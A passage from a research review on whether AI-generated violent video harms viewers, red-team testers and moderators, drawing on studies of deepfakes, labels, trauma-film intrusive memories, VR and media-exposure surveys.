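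Most of the evidence on moving images is about faces. In *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) showed 93 people angry, fearful, happy and sad expressions lasting just over a second. The clips were recordings, deepfakes or morphs, in which software gradually changes one photograph into another. Nobody told the viewers that any of the faces were artificial. The viewers perceived the deepfakes and the recordings similarly, but rated the morphs as less intense than the recordings for all four emotions.

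The morphs came from frames of the real recordings, so their weakness was probably the way they moved. Real expressions develop unevenly, with some parts of the face moving before others, while a morph moves everything at a steady rate. Early AI video often moved unnaturally too, which may have made it less affecting. Any such protection disappears as the generators improve. However, Becker and colleagues asked what emotion the face conveyed, not what the viewer felt.

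The experiments with photographs therefore probably apply to generated stills with little adjustment, as long as viewers hold the same beliefs about both. This is useful because there is much more research on photographs. The same assumption is reasonable for video, but less evidence supports it.

### Drawings and animation

Showing people a drawing of the hammer attack would be a stricter test of whether photographic realism matters. Few researchers seem to have shown people the same violent scene as a photograph and as a drawing. De Cesarei and Codispoti found that removing detail by blurring images reduced arousal, but this only partly answers the question, because a blurred photograph still looks like a photograph and a skilled artist can draw a wound in more detail than a camera would capture.

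*Empathy-Related Responses to Depicted People in Art Works*, a review of research on how people respond to figures in pictures, finds no direct link between how realistic an image is and how vividly a viewer experiences the scene. The review mentions brain-imaging studies of empathy for physical and social pain that used sketches or plainly artificial computer figures. It also suggests that medieval viewers may have treated religious paintings roughly as people now treat documentary photographs. If so, people who believe an event happened can treat a picture of it as a record even when it looks nothing like a photograph.

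More realism may not always produce a stronger response, either. Becker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Miller and colleagues in which people rated interactions with computer-generated faces as more like interactions with real humans when the faces were less realistic. One suggested reason is the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a figure that is almost lifelike. A slightly flawed video of an assault might therefore absorb viewers less than a good cartoon would, or it might disturb them more because the victim's face looks wrong. It would be a mistake to score animated violence as mild simply because it is animated.

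### Telling people that a photograph is artificial

The clearest evidence that belief matters comes from studies of sexual images. In *Real is the new sexy*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) reported two online studies whose plans they had registered before collecting data. All the pictures were real photographs of models in underwear or swimwear.

In the first study, researchers told 57 people that some of the 60 pictures they would see were AI-generated. The participants rated how sexually arousing each picture was and, in a separate task, how real it seemed. Pictures that seemed more real to people also tended to arouse them more (d = 0.34). It is unclear whether seeming real made the pictures more arousing or arousal made them seem more real.

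The second study settled that point by assigning the labels instead of asking viewers to judge. The researchers told 108 new participants that 30 of the pictures were by professional photographers and the other 30 were made by AI, and they swapped the two sets between participants. People found the same photographs more arousing when they believed the pictures were real (d = 0.43), by between a fifth and a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. The effect was similar for men and women, and it didn't depend on how arousing the picture already was or on people's attitudes to AI.

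An effect this small could partly come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. The instructions for the AI pictures said that the bodies "do not belong to real individuals", which may have encouraged lower ratings. The analysis also covered only heterosexual viewers, and pictures of people in underwear are much milder than pornography.

Marini and colleagues suggest that real people are more arousing because a viewer could, in principle, become intimate with them. A sexual deepfake of a classmate is artificial, but the classmate exists and the viewer knows her. The experiment tested how people respond when they think the person in an image is invented, so the lower arousal it found may not apply to such deepfakes at all.

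Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, used a similar deception with faces. They explained to 30 participants how AI can create faces nobody can tell from real ones, then showed them 180 photographs of smiling, neutral or angry people, each preceded by the word "REAL" or "FAKE". Participants rated how negative or positive each expression was on a scale from 1 to 101 while the researchers recorded their brain activity.

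Smiles received an average rating of 75.0 when participants thought the person was real and 73.1 when they thought the person was fake. Angry faces received about the same rating under either label. The brain recordings showed a similar pattern. Smiles differed from neutral faces in several early responses only when participants thought the faces were real, while angry faces produced their usual effects under either label. Eiserbeck and colleagues conclude that marking images as fake may not protect people from negative ones.

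That is plausible, and it fits the idea that the brain's defensive system reacts before a person considers whether a threat is real. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When the researchers directly tested whether the label changed the brain's response to a smile, they found no reliable effect on any brain measure. The label reliably changed the ratings, but by less than two points out of a hundred. Since the reduction for smiles was so small, the experiment is poorly suited to ruling out a small reduction for anger. It also used photographs of angry strangers, which are very different from a video of a murder.

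### Violence presented as real or staged

Several experiments suggest that people react less strongly to violence they think is staged, and so that negative material does not escape the discount. Marini and colleagues cite two on violent television, by Thomas and Tell (1974) and Geen (1975), in which clips provoked less anger when viewers believed they were false. Mocaiber and colleagues (2010, 2011) told people that some unpleasant pictures were fictional and found weaker responses on brain measures associated with negative emotion.

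Marini and colleagues also describe experiments by another team in which people said film clips affected them more when presented as documentary rather than fiction, although their bodily arousal did not differ reliably. In the team's later experiments with pictures, people judged negative scenes as less intense when they believed the scenes were fake. This reduction was larger for people who scored well on a memory test that requires constantly updating what one holds in mind.

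The link with memory suggests that the discount takes some mental effort, because the viewer has to remember that the event never happened while looking at something that appears to be happening. This may be harder for someone who is tired or doing another task at the same time. The experiments didn't test that, but it would matter for people who review violent clips for hours.

These results can be reconciled with those of Eiserbeck and colleagues. Participants in that experiment judged the expression on a face, and a computer-generated angry face still looks angry. The experiments on staged violence measured viewers' own reactions, which can change more. Knowing that a scene is fictional may also reassure people more than knowing that an image is artificial, since most people are used to watching actors pretend to be hurt. On balance, people probably do report somewhat weaker feelings about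 negative material when they believe it isn't real. It is less certain that their physical reactions also weaken, because the experiments disagree.

Very few experiments have used graphic violence. The review *It matters what you see* reports that most experiments on media violence have used fictional images from video games, and only a few have used real images. It points out that viewers of fiction can calm themselves by paying attention to how the scene was made, such as by admiring the fake blood, but viewers of a real killing cannot.

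Generated violence is an awkward case for this argument because it is as unreal as violence in a video game but may show no visible sign of how it was made. The obvious experiment would show people a convincing generated assault and tell half of them that it was real, but getting ethical approval would be hard. Until someone runs a similar experiment, estimates of how much believing a violent video is artificial reduces its effect have to rely on studies that used underwear pictures, faces and old television clips.

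### How often viewers recognise generated video

Knowing that a clip is artificial can't help viewers who mistake it for real footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production to judge whether each of 36 silent clips was real or artificial. Half were real. The clips lasted about ten seconds and showed film-like scenes, historical footage or nature. People were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

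How often viewers recognised a clip as generated depended heavily on how the team had made it. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that began as a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond the edge of the frame, and 43% of those made with Google's Veo 3 from a written prompt alone. They therefore took the prompt-only clips for real footage more often than not. A written prompt is also the easiest way to request a clip of a hammer attack. The 43% is a rough estimate because it comes from only six clips, which the team had picked as the best of several attempts.

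Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called slightly more than half of all the clips real. This suggests that they had no general bias towards thinking clips were artificial, although Sarfraz and colleagues describe one. Viewers were mostly suspicious of nature footage, where they called fewer than half of the real clips real.

A larger experiment found almost the same overall accuracy, but participants had less trouble with generated clips. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults on clips of everyday scenes, including ones generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly classified 62.5% of all clips and 61.5% of the generated ones. The team collected the data in November 2025, so people would probably do worse with clips from the best models of a year later.

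People were also poor judges of their own skill. The least accurate quarter got 45% right, slightly worse than guessing, but had expected to get 59%. When people thought a clip was real, those who were overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share it with friends or family. If the same holds for violent clips, some of the people who share a generated video of a killing will be those most convinced that it is real.

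Neither experiment is a good model of someone scrolling through a feed. The participants knew that some clips were artificial and had to make a decision about each one, whereas most people online aren't looking for fakes. But a post online also comes with an account name, a caption and comments, any of which might show that a clip is artificial. Sound, which both experiments left out, might also help, but it is unlikely to be a reliable clue. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research in which people took a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time.

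None of the clips in these two experiments was about violence, and emotion may affect whether viewers think a clip is real. Marini and colleagues cite an experiment by Azevedo and colleagues (2020) with supposed news photographs, in which people seemed to take a strong reaction as a sign that a picture was real. A viewer who feels sick while watching a generated assault may therefore become more convinced that it is real. If so, viewers would be least likely to discount the most upsetting clips as artificial.

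### What labels change

Labels can affect whether people believe an image. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels, another saw those six labelled "AI-generated", and a third saw them labelled "Misleading". Participants then said whether they thought the pictured events had happened. Both labels reduced belief in the artificial images by about 0.27 standard deviations.

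This is a modest effect for a label that says outright that AI made the picture. Some people may not have noticed the label, and others may have reasoned that an altered photograph can still show a real event. Seeing the labels also made people slightly more inclined to believe images without them, an effect about a fifth as large. If a platform labels most generated clips but misses some, those it misses may seem a little more trustworthy than if it had labelled nothing.

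A rough calculation suggests that a label might have little effect on a viewer's emotions. In the first study by Marini and colleagues, how real a picture seemed accounted for about 3% of the variation in arousal ratings, a correlation of about 0.17. If that correlation were causal, lowering belief by 0.27 standard deviations would lower arousal by 0.27 × 0.17, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The calculation is imprecise because it combines sexual pictures with Instagram posts, but even an effect several times larger would be small.

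The timing of a label could reduce its effect further. Eiserbeck and colleagues gave participants at least a second to take in the word "FAKE" before the face appeared. A label in the corner of a clip appears at the same time as the blood, which may be too late to soften the first reaction. A warning screen before the clip would be closer to what the experiment tested.

A label can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a clip any easier to watch, because it can affect what viewers believe and do. It may stop someone from calling the police about an invented murder, or from blaming a real person for it.

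### Testers, moderators and the public

Unlike the people in the detection experiments, a red-teamer who has just typed a request for a hammer attack knows for certain that the result is artificial. Any reduction in harm that comes from knowing this could therefore apply every time.

Knowing that a video is artificial can also change how a person watches it. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them made with Veo 3.1. Participants first watched 20 clips to describe them, then another 20 to identify which were AI-generated. They classified 66.4% of the second set correctly.

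When people were looking for fakes, their eyes rested for less time on each spot in the generated clips and moved further between spots. In one clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on the apparatus beside it turns into two. People who were simply watching looked mainly at the balloon, while those looking for fakes spent more time on the stick. Whether a clip was generated made almost no difference to where people looked.

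A tester who is checking a violent clip for errors might likewise spend less time looking at the injuries, much as viewers of fiction calm themselves by thinking about how a scene was made. But the clips in the experiment showed objects, animals and sports, with no identifiable people, and a wound may hold attention much more strongly. Red-teamers also tend to have a different task, which is to decide whether a clip breaks the rules. To do this, they have to look closely at what is happening and to whom, which draws their attention back to the injuries.

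Unlike testers, content moderators can't be certain that a clip is generated, because they see real and generated clips mixed together. Assuming that a killing is probably AI would be unreliable and risky, since a real victim may need help. Moderators should arguably treat doubtful clips as real, but then they also lose the relief of believing that what they see is artificial.

It is safest to assume that many members of the public will mistake a realistic generated clip for a recording and react to it much as they would to a real one. It is reasonable to expect testers to be slightly less upset than they would be by a recording. It would be rash to assume that they will also have fewer intrusions, because none of these experiments measured intrusions and people can have them even after films they know to be fictional.

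## Experiments on intrusive memories and length of exposure

Someone who calms down within minutes of watching a violent clip may still have intrusive memories of its worst moment days later. Researchers study what makes these memories more likely using the trauma film paradigm, which grew out of experiments with unpleasant films in the 1960s.

### How the trauma film paradigm works

Researchers first screen out people the film might harm. *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories* (Ogden, Jobson and Drummond, 2026) describes an Australian experiment that excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with PTSD, has depression or panic disorder, or takes medication for anxiety. It also excludes people who have already seen either of its two films, and people who speak conversational French, because one film has French dialogue without subtitles.

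Those who pass rate their mood before and after watching the film, and the change shows the film's immediate effect. In *Computer Game Play Reduces Intrusive Memories of Experimental Trauma via Reconsolidation-Update Mechanisms* (James, Bonsall and colleagues, 2015), volunteers rated how sad, hopeless, depressed, fearful, horrified and anxious they felt at both points. They sat alone in a darkened room and watched 12 minutes of footage made up of eleven scenes, including a man drowning and a van hitting a teenager who was looking at his phone. They were told to imagine they were there as bystanders.

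For the next week, participants kept a diary with a section for each morning, afternoon and evening. Whenever a moment from the film came back involuntarily, they noted it and described what they had seen. Memories they had recalled on purpose and thoughts that consisted only of words did not count. The researchers used the descriptions to check that each intrusion came from the film before counting it.

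*Low emotional response to traumatic footage is associated with an absence of analogue flashbacks* (Clark, Mackay and Holmes, 2014) pooled data from 16 such experiments, using only the 458 people who had watched the film without any further treatment. These participants recorded 2,532 intrusions, or about 5.5 each. The number varied widely from person to person (the standard deviation was 6.5), and 71 people (15.5%) had none.

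Researchers pick films that they know produce intrusions, so 5.5 should not be read as the usual result of watching violent footage. *Efficacy of stimulus discrimination training for reducing unwanted memories in student journalists* used earlier studies and pilot tests to find film segments that would keep producing intrusions for three to seven days. Someone who scrolls past a clip is also not told to imagine being there.

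Clark and colleagues examined why some people had no intrusions and found that the main difference was that their mood had worsened less during the film. Each extra point of negative mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied the odds of having at least one intrusion by 1.72. This supports treating the immediate emotional reaction as a possible step towards harm, but it also suggests that a small extra reaction would only slightly raise the share of viewers who have intrusions. If motion worsened mood by 0.2 points, about the size of the gap in arousal that Farkas and colleagues found between unpleasant videos and stills, the share with at least one intrusion would rise from 84.5% to about 86%. This is only a rough estimate, because arousal and mood are different and the link between mood and intrusions may not be causal.

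People who recognised more of the film's contents a week later were not reliably more or less likely to have had intrusions. The finding that people recognise moving scenes better than stills is therefore weak evidence about which form leaves more unwanted memories.

### Intrusions from films people know to be fictional

Some trauma films show real injury and death, such as the compilation used in *Can Playing the Computer Game "Tetris" Reduce the Build-Up of Flashbacks*. Others are fictional. *Virtual reality, real emotions* (Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that used *Salò*, an Italian feature film notorious for its scenes of torture. Viewers had an average of 4.4 intrusions in the following week, even though they said in interviews that they knew throughout that they were watching actors.

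Those intrusions were only mildly arousing, and people found them easy to control. Knowing that the film was acted might have made the intrusions milder, but the experiment can't show by how much because it had no group that believed the events were real. It does show that being certain that a clip is artificial won't reliably prevent intrusions in a red-teamer.

The film's subject may matter more. Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann cite average numbers of intrusions in the three days after viewing that range from 1.6 for a film of traffic accidents to 5.9 for a rape scene from a feature film.

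### Film compared with virtual reality

Unlike video with sound, virtual reality (VR) lets viewers look around the scene and move through it. The theories of Brewin and of Ehlers and Clark imply that richer sensory detail leaves more intrusive memories. If so, VR should leave more of them than a film of the same events.

In *A virtual reality paradigm as an analogue to real-life trauma*, Cuperus, Klaassen and colleagues (2017) showed 25 people just under seven minutes of rape and violence from the feature film *Irréversible*. Another 25 used a game controller to walk through a virtual-reality manor with slamming doors, a falling cabinet and a poltergeist. Over the following week, the film group averaged 3.60 intrusive memories and the VR group 3.48. But when people recalled the moment they found most unpleasant, the film group rated the memory as more emotional (69 out of 100, against 51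 for the VR group).

A haunted house is much milder than a rape scene, so the near-equal counts have at least two explanations. Being inside the scene may have made up for the milder content, or the number of intrusions may not depend much on immersion or content. The VR group did feel more personally involved, and their anxiety rose more, while the film group became angrier. The experiment was too small to show that the two forms cause equal numbers of intrusions. Judging from the spread of the counts, the true difference could be about two intrusions a week in either direction, which is more than half the average.

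Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann tried to match the content more closely. Nineteen people watched a man beat his lover in a scene from *The Killer Inside Me*. Twenty others used a VR headset to watch a computer-generated man beat his lover in a dark alley, with movements captured from real people and voices recorded by actors. Both attacks lasted two and a half minutes. The VR group felt much more physically present but averaged 2.75 intrusions, compared with 3.68 in the film group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The film group's intrusions were more distressing, at 21 out of 100 compared with 8 in the VR group.

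As a precaution, the researchers had made the VR attack less bloody than the one in the film and left out close-ups of the woman's face, so the two versions differed in what probably matters most. The researchers also excluded a film viewer who had recorded 43 intrusions. Including that person would have raised the film group's average from 3.68 to 5.65. With groups of about 20, a single unusually sensitive viewer can create or hide a difference between two forms of media.

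Both teams recommend comparing a VR scene with a flat-screen version of the same scene. Without that comparison, these experiments can't show whether immersion adds to intrusions. They do show that computer graphics can cause intrusions, since people had about three in the week after seeing fictional characters and places. Photographic realism is evidently not necessary, although it may increase the number of intrusions.

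People with more vivid imaginations had more intrusions in the VR group, but not in the film group. Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann suspected that the dark alley in VR left viewers room to picture what they couldn't see, whereas the film showed the injuries close up in daylight. If so, an attack described in text or audio, which leaves even more to the imagination, might affect some people nearly as badly as a video and others only mildly. The VR group had only 20 people, though, so the finding may be due to chance.

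### Spoken accounts, silent film and stills

*Psychophysiological reactivity, coping behaviour and intrusive memories upon multisensory Virtual Reality* (Schweizer, Renner and colleagues, 2018) compared VR with a spoken script. Each of the 127 participants went through a harmless trip to an underground car park and a traumatic one, in random order. The traumatic trip included an explosion, a burning car and an injured man crying for help. Sixty-six people experienced it in VR, while the other 61 closed their eyes and imagined it as a narrator described it. The experimenter sprayed the smell of smoke into the room for both groups.

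One day later, the VR group reported an average of 2.28 intrusive images and the script group 1.35, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The VR group also worried more about the images. A week after the experiment, the groups did not differ reliably on a questionnaire about intrusions, avoidance and hyperarousal, and the script group's overall score was slightly higher (10.9 against 8.7).

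An effect of half a standard deviation is not trivial, but some factors unrelated to form have effects at least as large. Ogden and colleagues cite experiments in which people who napped after a trauma film had fewer intrusions than people who stayed awake, by 0.38 standard deviations in one and 0.69 in another.

The experiment is also an imperfect guide to generated text and audio. The script group had practised forming vivid mental images, unlike someone reading a chatbot's reply, so the true gap might be wider. On the other hand, VR users could walk about and fight the fire, unlike people watching an ordinary video, so the gap between text and video might be narrower. The script was a narrator's description, and a realistic recording of a man screaming might have had a stronger effect.

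Many film experiments count only intrusive images, which may also make words and sounds seem safer than they are. Schweizer and colleagues asked about intrusive thoughts and, separately, about intrusive sounds and smells. The VR group had more of both, but neither difference was statistically reliable. In *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, a drug trial that recorded both visual and non-visual intrusions, 61 of 267 were not visual. A study that played people an audio clip and counted only the images in their diaries could miss much of the clip's effect.

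Films can cause intrusions without sound. In *Prefrontal-posterior coupling while observing the suffering of other people* (Reiser, Weiss and colleagues, 2014), 121 women watched about ten minutes of car accidents and other disasters without sound, and recorded an average of 1.7 intrusive images over the next week. That is about a third of the pooled average of 5.5, but the difference does not show that sound increases the number. The study had no group that heard the sound, and the film of traffic accidents that Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann mention produced a similarly low figure over three days.

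McDonough and colleagues found in their simulated moderation task that still pictures also cause intrusions. In *Sex differences in intrusive memories following trauma*, people reported an average of 0.55 intrusions after negative pictures, 0.09 after positive ones and 0.04 after neutral ones. Women reported about twice as many as men after the negative pictures (0.73 against 0.37). These averages are lower than those for films, but the difference can't be attributed to motion alone, because the experiment did not include a film and sets of photographs also differ from trauma films in content, length and instructions.

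A still from a film can also trigger memories of the film. A week after volunteers watched a film, James and colleagues showed them one blurred frame from each scene, for two seconds each, and then counted their intrusive memories. A person who has seen a violent clip may therefore react strongly to its thumbnail, even if the thumbnail would have had little effect on its own.

The content of intrusive memories is only indirect evidence of how motion and sound affect harm. Clark and Mackay (2015) write in *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* that patients rarely relive an event from beginning to end. They usually re-experience one specific moment at a time, known as a hotspot, so a single well-chosen still might be as harmful as a clip. But people's descriptions often include movement and sound. After watching footage of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in *Qualitative analysis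 of hotspots and intrusive memories after viewing an aversive film* described people being dragged from their homes and a nurse screaming and crying. A photograph of the nurse might have come back just as often. Testing this would require showing one group the clip and another group a frame from it, then having both record their intrusive memories in the same kind of diary.

### Longer clips and more scenes

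If harm increased in proportion to viewing time, the longest films should leave by far the most intrusions. The experiments don't show that pattern.

| Material | Length of distressing material | Average intrusions | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beating in a feature film | 2.5 minutes | 3.68 | Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann |
| Rape and violence in a feature film | 6.8 minutes | 3.60 | Cuperus and colleagues |
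| Eleven clips without sound | About 10 minutes | 1.7 | Reiser and colleagues |
| Eleven distressing clips | 15 minutes | 5.25 and 5.58 (two groups) | *Investigation of the impact of total sleep deprivation at home* |

The 15-minute compilation had six times as much distressing footage as the beating but led to only about one and a half times as many intrusions. Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann excluded a viewer who had 43 intrusions. With that viewer included, the shortest film would have had the highest average. The experiments used different films and people, and the last one counted intrusions for six days rather than seven, so the table can't show how much each extra minute adds. Still, given these results, a simple rule such as counting a two-minute clip as twice as harmful as a one-minute clip looks hard to defend.

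A scene's content seems to matter more than its length. In the 15-minute compilation, a clip of a person cutting their own face accounted for 17% of the intrusive memories, almost twice the 9% expected if all eleven clips had been equally memorable. News footage of the Rwandan genocide accounted for 4%, so the scale of the real suffering was evidently a poor predictor of which clips viewers would remember involuntarily.

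*The neural basis of flashback formation* and a later brain-scanning experiment, *Intrusive memories to traumatic footage*, compared scenes within a film. The researchers used diaries from earlier viewers to select 20 scenes that had caused intrusions in at least some people and 16 that had never caused any. A typical scene in the first set showed emergency workers at an accident with an injured victim, while a typical scene in the second showed emergency workers around the accident but no visible death or injury.

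In the earlier experiment, the scenes that had caused intrusions lasted 5 to 37 seconds and the others 5 to 36. The scenes that had caused intrusions were longer on average (22.5 seconds against 16.4), and the difference only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers were trying to match the lengths rather than test their effect, so length could still have played a small part.

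Scenes of about five seconds can therefore be long enough to cause intrusive memories, and current video generators can easily make longer clips. But the scenes came from a 21-minute film, which gave viewers time to become absorbed and to learn who the victims were. A five-second clip that appears between two cookery videos might affect viewers less, or it might affect them more because it is sudden.

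A longer clip usually shows more events, so researchers would have to separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of events. They could show one group a ten-second hammer attack, a second group the same attack followed by 50 seconds of an empty stairwell, and a third group a minute containing several attacks. If only the third group had more intrusive memories, the number of violent events would be a better measure than length. None of the experiments described here did this, but the comparison of scenes suggests that the empty stairwell would add little. If so, a generator's maximum clip length is useful to an assessor mainly as an indication of how much violence a user can fit into one clip.

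### Repetition, habituation and sensitisation

Repetition could reduce harm through habituation or increase it through sensitisation, in which each exposure makes the next reaction stronger. Watching one clip many times also differs from watching many clips once, even if the total hours are the same.

Repeated contact with something frightening can help people, as it does in exposure therapy for PTSD, where a patient returns to one familiar event with a therapist's help. But red-teamers see a new attack each time, so they can't get used to any particular one.

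In the diaries, intrusions faded after a single film. People in the doxycycline trial averaged 3.47 intrusions over eight days, and these became less frequent, less distressing and less vivid as the week went on. However, the volunteers had a quiet week to recover. A tester who watches more violent clips the next morning may not recover in the same way, so the fading is not evidence that daily exposure is safe. Clark and Mackay cite surveys that link hours of watching news about terrorist attacks with later symptoms, but these associations don't establish that the viewing caused the symptoms.

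There is some indirect evidence about sensitisation. Clark and colleagues found no reliable link between the number of earlier traumatic events people had experienced and whether they had intrusions from the film. In *Sex differences in intrusive memories following trauma*, people with PTSD reported an average of 0.44 intrusions across all types of picture, compared with 0.17 for people who had been through trauma without developing PTSD and 0.06 for those with no trauma. The last two groups did not differ reliably.

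So past exposure alone doesn't seem to make people much more prone to intrusions. Having PTSD does seem to, unless the same vulnerability leads to both. Neither study followed people through repeated viewing. Individual differences in habituation may also matter. Schweizer and colleagues cite research that found a higher risk of PTSD in people whose skin conductance was slower to settle after repeated startling sounds. A group of moderators could therefore become calmer on average while a few of them did not.

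### What a one-week diary can show about illness

A daily diary is a reasonable measure of intrusive memories. *Using a daily diary for monitoring intrusive memories of trauma* drew on four clinical studies and seven laboratory ones, in all of which people recorded the same kind of spontaneous image. Patients in the clinical studies recorded memories of their own car crashes and assaults, and volunteers in the laboratory studies recorded memories of a film. If researchers randomly assigned people to a clip or a still and the clip group recorded more intrusions, that would be good evidence that the clip caused the increase.

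If a clip caused more intrusive memories over a week, that would be weak evidence that it was more likely to cause PTSD. A week is too short to diagnose PTSD, and the number of intrusions may not be the most important measure. Dibbets and Schulte-Ostermann cite research suggesting that the severity of PTSD depends less on how often memories return than on how distressing they are, whether they seem to be happening now, and whether they lack context. In their own study, people who watched the film rated their control over the intrusions at 72 out of 100.

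Watching a film also leaves out much of what makes trauma damaging. *The effect of sleep on intrusive memories in daily life* points out that viewers are in no physical danger and that a film clip is unlikely to change what they believe about themselves or the world. The point about beliefs might be less true of moderators who see real cruelty every day. Clark and Mackay note that intrusive memories can carry guilt and shame as well as fear. A volunteer watching a researcher's film has little reason to feel guilt or shame, but red-teamers might, because they asked for the scene.

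The evidence is also limited because researchers often screen out the people most likely to become ill. A film that causes a few manageable intrusions in healthy students could do more harm to someone with a history of PTSD, and an employer can't assume that all its testers would have passed the screening.

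## Surveys of audiences and of people who view disturbing material for work

Surveys can include people whom the film experiments leave out, such as viewers with a history of depression and workers who have reviewed violent files for years. But researchers did not assign these people to see a clip or a photograph, and most of the surveys had no question about which they saw.

### News coverage of attacks

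*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 American adults, taken two to four weeks after the bombing in April 2013. People estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombing during the first week after it. The researchers added up the hours for television, radio, print, online news and social media, so three hours of watching television while scrolling through social media counted as six. People also rated 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge, which gave a total score between 30 and 180.

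The average total was 43. People who reported six or more hours a day of media exposure to the bombing scored about 16 points higher than those who reported less than an hour and a half, after adjustment for factors including earlier diagnoses of anxiety and depression. Direct exposure added only about 6 points. The claim that media exposure can be worse than being there is based on this comparison, but "direct exposure" mostly meant knowing someone who was there. Nearly 10% of the sample counted as directly exposed, but only about 1% had been at or near the site.

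It is also unclear how much of the stress came from the coverage. Holman and colleagues think the influence most plausibly runs both ways, with upset people seeking out coverage that then keeps them upset. They had data on most people's television habits and mental health from before the bombing, and controlling for these barely changed the result. The heavy viewers are therefore unlikely to have been simply anxious people or people who always watch a lot. Some may still have been badly frightened on the first day and kept watching because of it.

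The amount of blood people see in the coverage seems to matter separately from how many hours of it they see. *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* followed up 3,598 of the same people six months after the attack. The more often they had seen bloody images, the more post-traumatic symptoms, fear of terrorism and trouble with daily life they had. *It matters what you see* reports that this held after adjustment for hours of coverage. The finding fits the film experiments, in which a scene's content mattered more than its length. However, frightened people may also be more likely to notice and remember blood.

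Robert, Stene and colleagues (2021) found a similar link between viewing time and symptoms in *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, a French survey of 1,760 people taken seven months after the Paris attacks of November 2015. People who had spent more than four hours a day looking at images of the attacks on television or the internet scored 4.7 points higher on an 80-point scale of post-traumatic symptoms than those who had spent less than two. Heavy users of social media scored 6.8 points higher than people who hadn't used it.

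The social media question was about exchanging information on the attacks, which would include asking friends whether they were safe, and the two estimates are imprecise enough to overlap. The results therefore don't show that raw phone footage does more harm than edited television. Among people directly exposed to the attacks, media exposure had no reliable link with symptoms, perhaps because their own experience mattered far more than anything on a screen.

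More coverage doesn't always go with more distress. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* found that, around the first anniversary of the Boston Marathon bombing, people reported less distress and startled less in response to threats when there had been more coverage of the marathon. The result for distress was weak and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, anniversary coverage presumably includes many memorials and runners, so hours of coverage can be a poor measure of how much violence someone has seen.

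### Television, newspapers and sound

The closest comparison of forms of media in the older surveys is between television and print. Redmond (2019), in *The Role of Graphic Sounds and Images of a Mass Violence Event*, describes two studies of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one, people who got their news from television had more negative feelings afterwards. In the other, exposure to television increased the risk of post-traumatic symptoms, but exposure to other media did not.

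Television differs from newspapers in more than motion and sound. The first study also found that television reports used more language of blame and praise than newspapers. According to a summary of the Boston project on Grantome, a database of research grants, people's exposure to graphic images was tied specifically to television and online news. People who chose television may therefore have seen more graphic images as well as more motion.

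Social media has made it harder to separate the effects of photographs and videos. After the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, *Shared social identity and media transmission of trauma* asked people how many hours they had spent on each of five sources, one of which was "pictures and/or videos on social media". The study therefore couldn't separate time spent on photographs from time spent on videos within that source. The Israeli study of the 7 October 2023 attack asked specifically about gory videos, but an association with videos can't show that photographs would have had a weaker one.

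Redmond's own survey comes closest to measuring form. In it, 4,342 Americans reported how often they had seen or heard coverage of the Boston bombing as pictures with sound, pictures without sound, and sound without pictures. All three predicted acute stress in the first weeks. At 18 months, it was pictures with sound that predicted symptoms.

This somewhat supports the idea that richer material has longer-lasting effects. However, pictures with sound probably came largely from television, which differs from other sources in other ways too. The survey also separated sound from pictures, but not motion from stillness.

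Redmond then tested the question in two experiments with news clips of mass violence. Students were randomly assigned to graphic video with sound, the graphic video alone, the graphic sound alone, or commentators talking about the events. The first experiment had 112 students, too few to detect differences between the four groups. In the second, 321 students took part online, and the two groups that saw the graphic video had worse reactions, including more distress and fear. Redmond concludes that graphic sounds may also put people at risk, though less so. The experiments partly separate the effects of sound and pictures, but they don't isolate the effect of motion because no group saw stills.

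Sound may affect listeners more when they picture what they hear. Redmond cites an experiment by Krans and colleagues (2011) in which some people watched a film of road accidents while others heard only the audio and imagined the scenes. Both groups had the same number of intrusions and found them equally distressing. In another experiment, people who imagined an unpleasant scenario became more anxious than people who focused on the meaning of the words.

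Even a single video might have lasting effects. Redmond and three colleagues found that about a quarter of a representative American sample had watched at least part of an Islamic State beheading video. Over a year later, those who had watched were more distressed than those who had not. But people who had experienced violence or feared terrorism were more likely to watch, so the video may not have caused the difference.

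### Content moderators

Moderators have less choice about what they see. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), by Ruth Spence and colleagues, surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. The survey included the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week, and 53% of moderators scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups. Of the 213 who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 finished the whole survey.

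Moderators who saw distressing content every day had higher scores for distress and secondary trauma (trauma-like symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less than once a month. Both differences were no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks.

Spence and colleagues take this as a sign that good working conditions protect moderators from the content. It may also be that moderators who see the worst content tend to have the worst conditions. To show that good conditions protect moderators, the researchers would need to test whether daily exposure harms moderators less when they have supportive colleagues.

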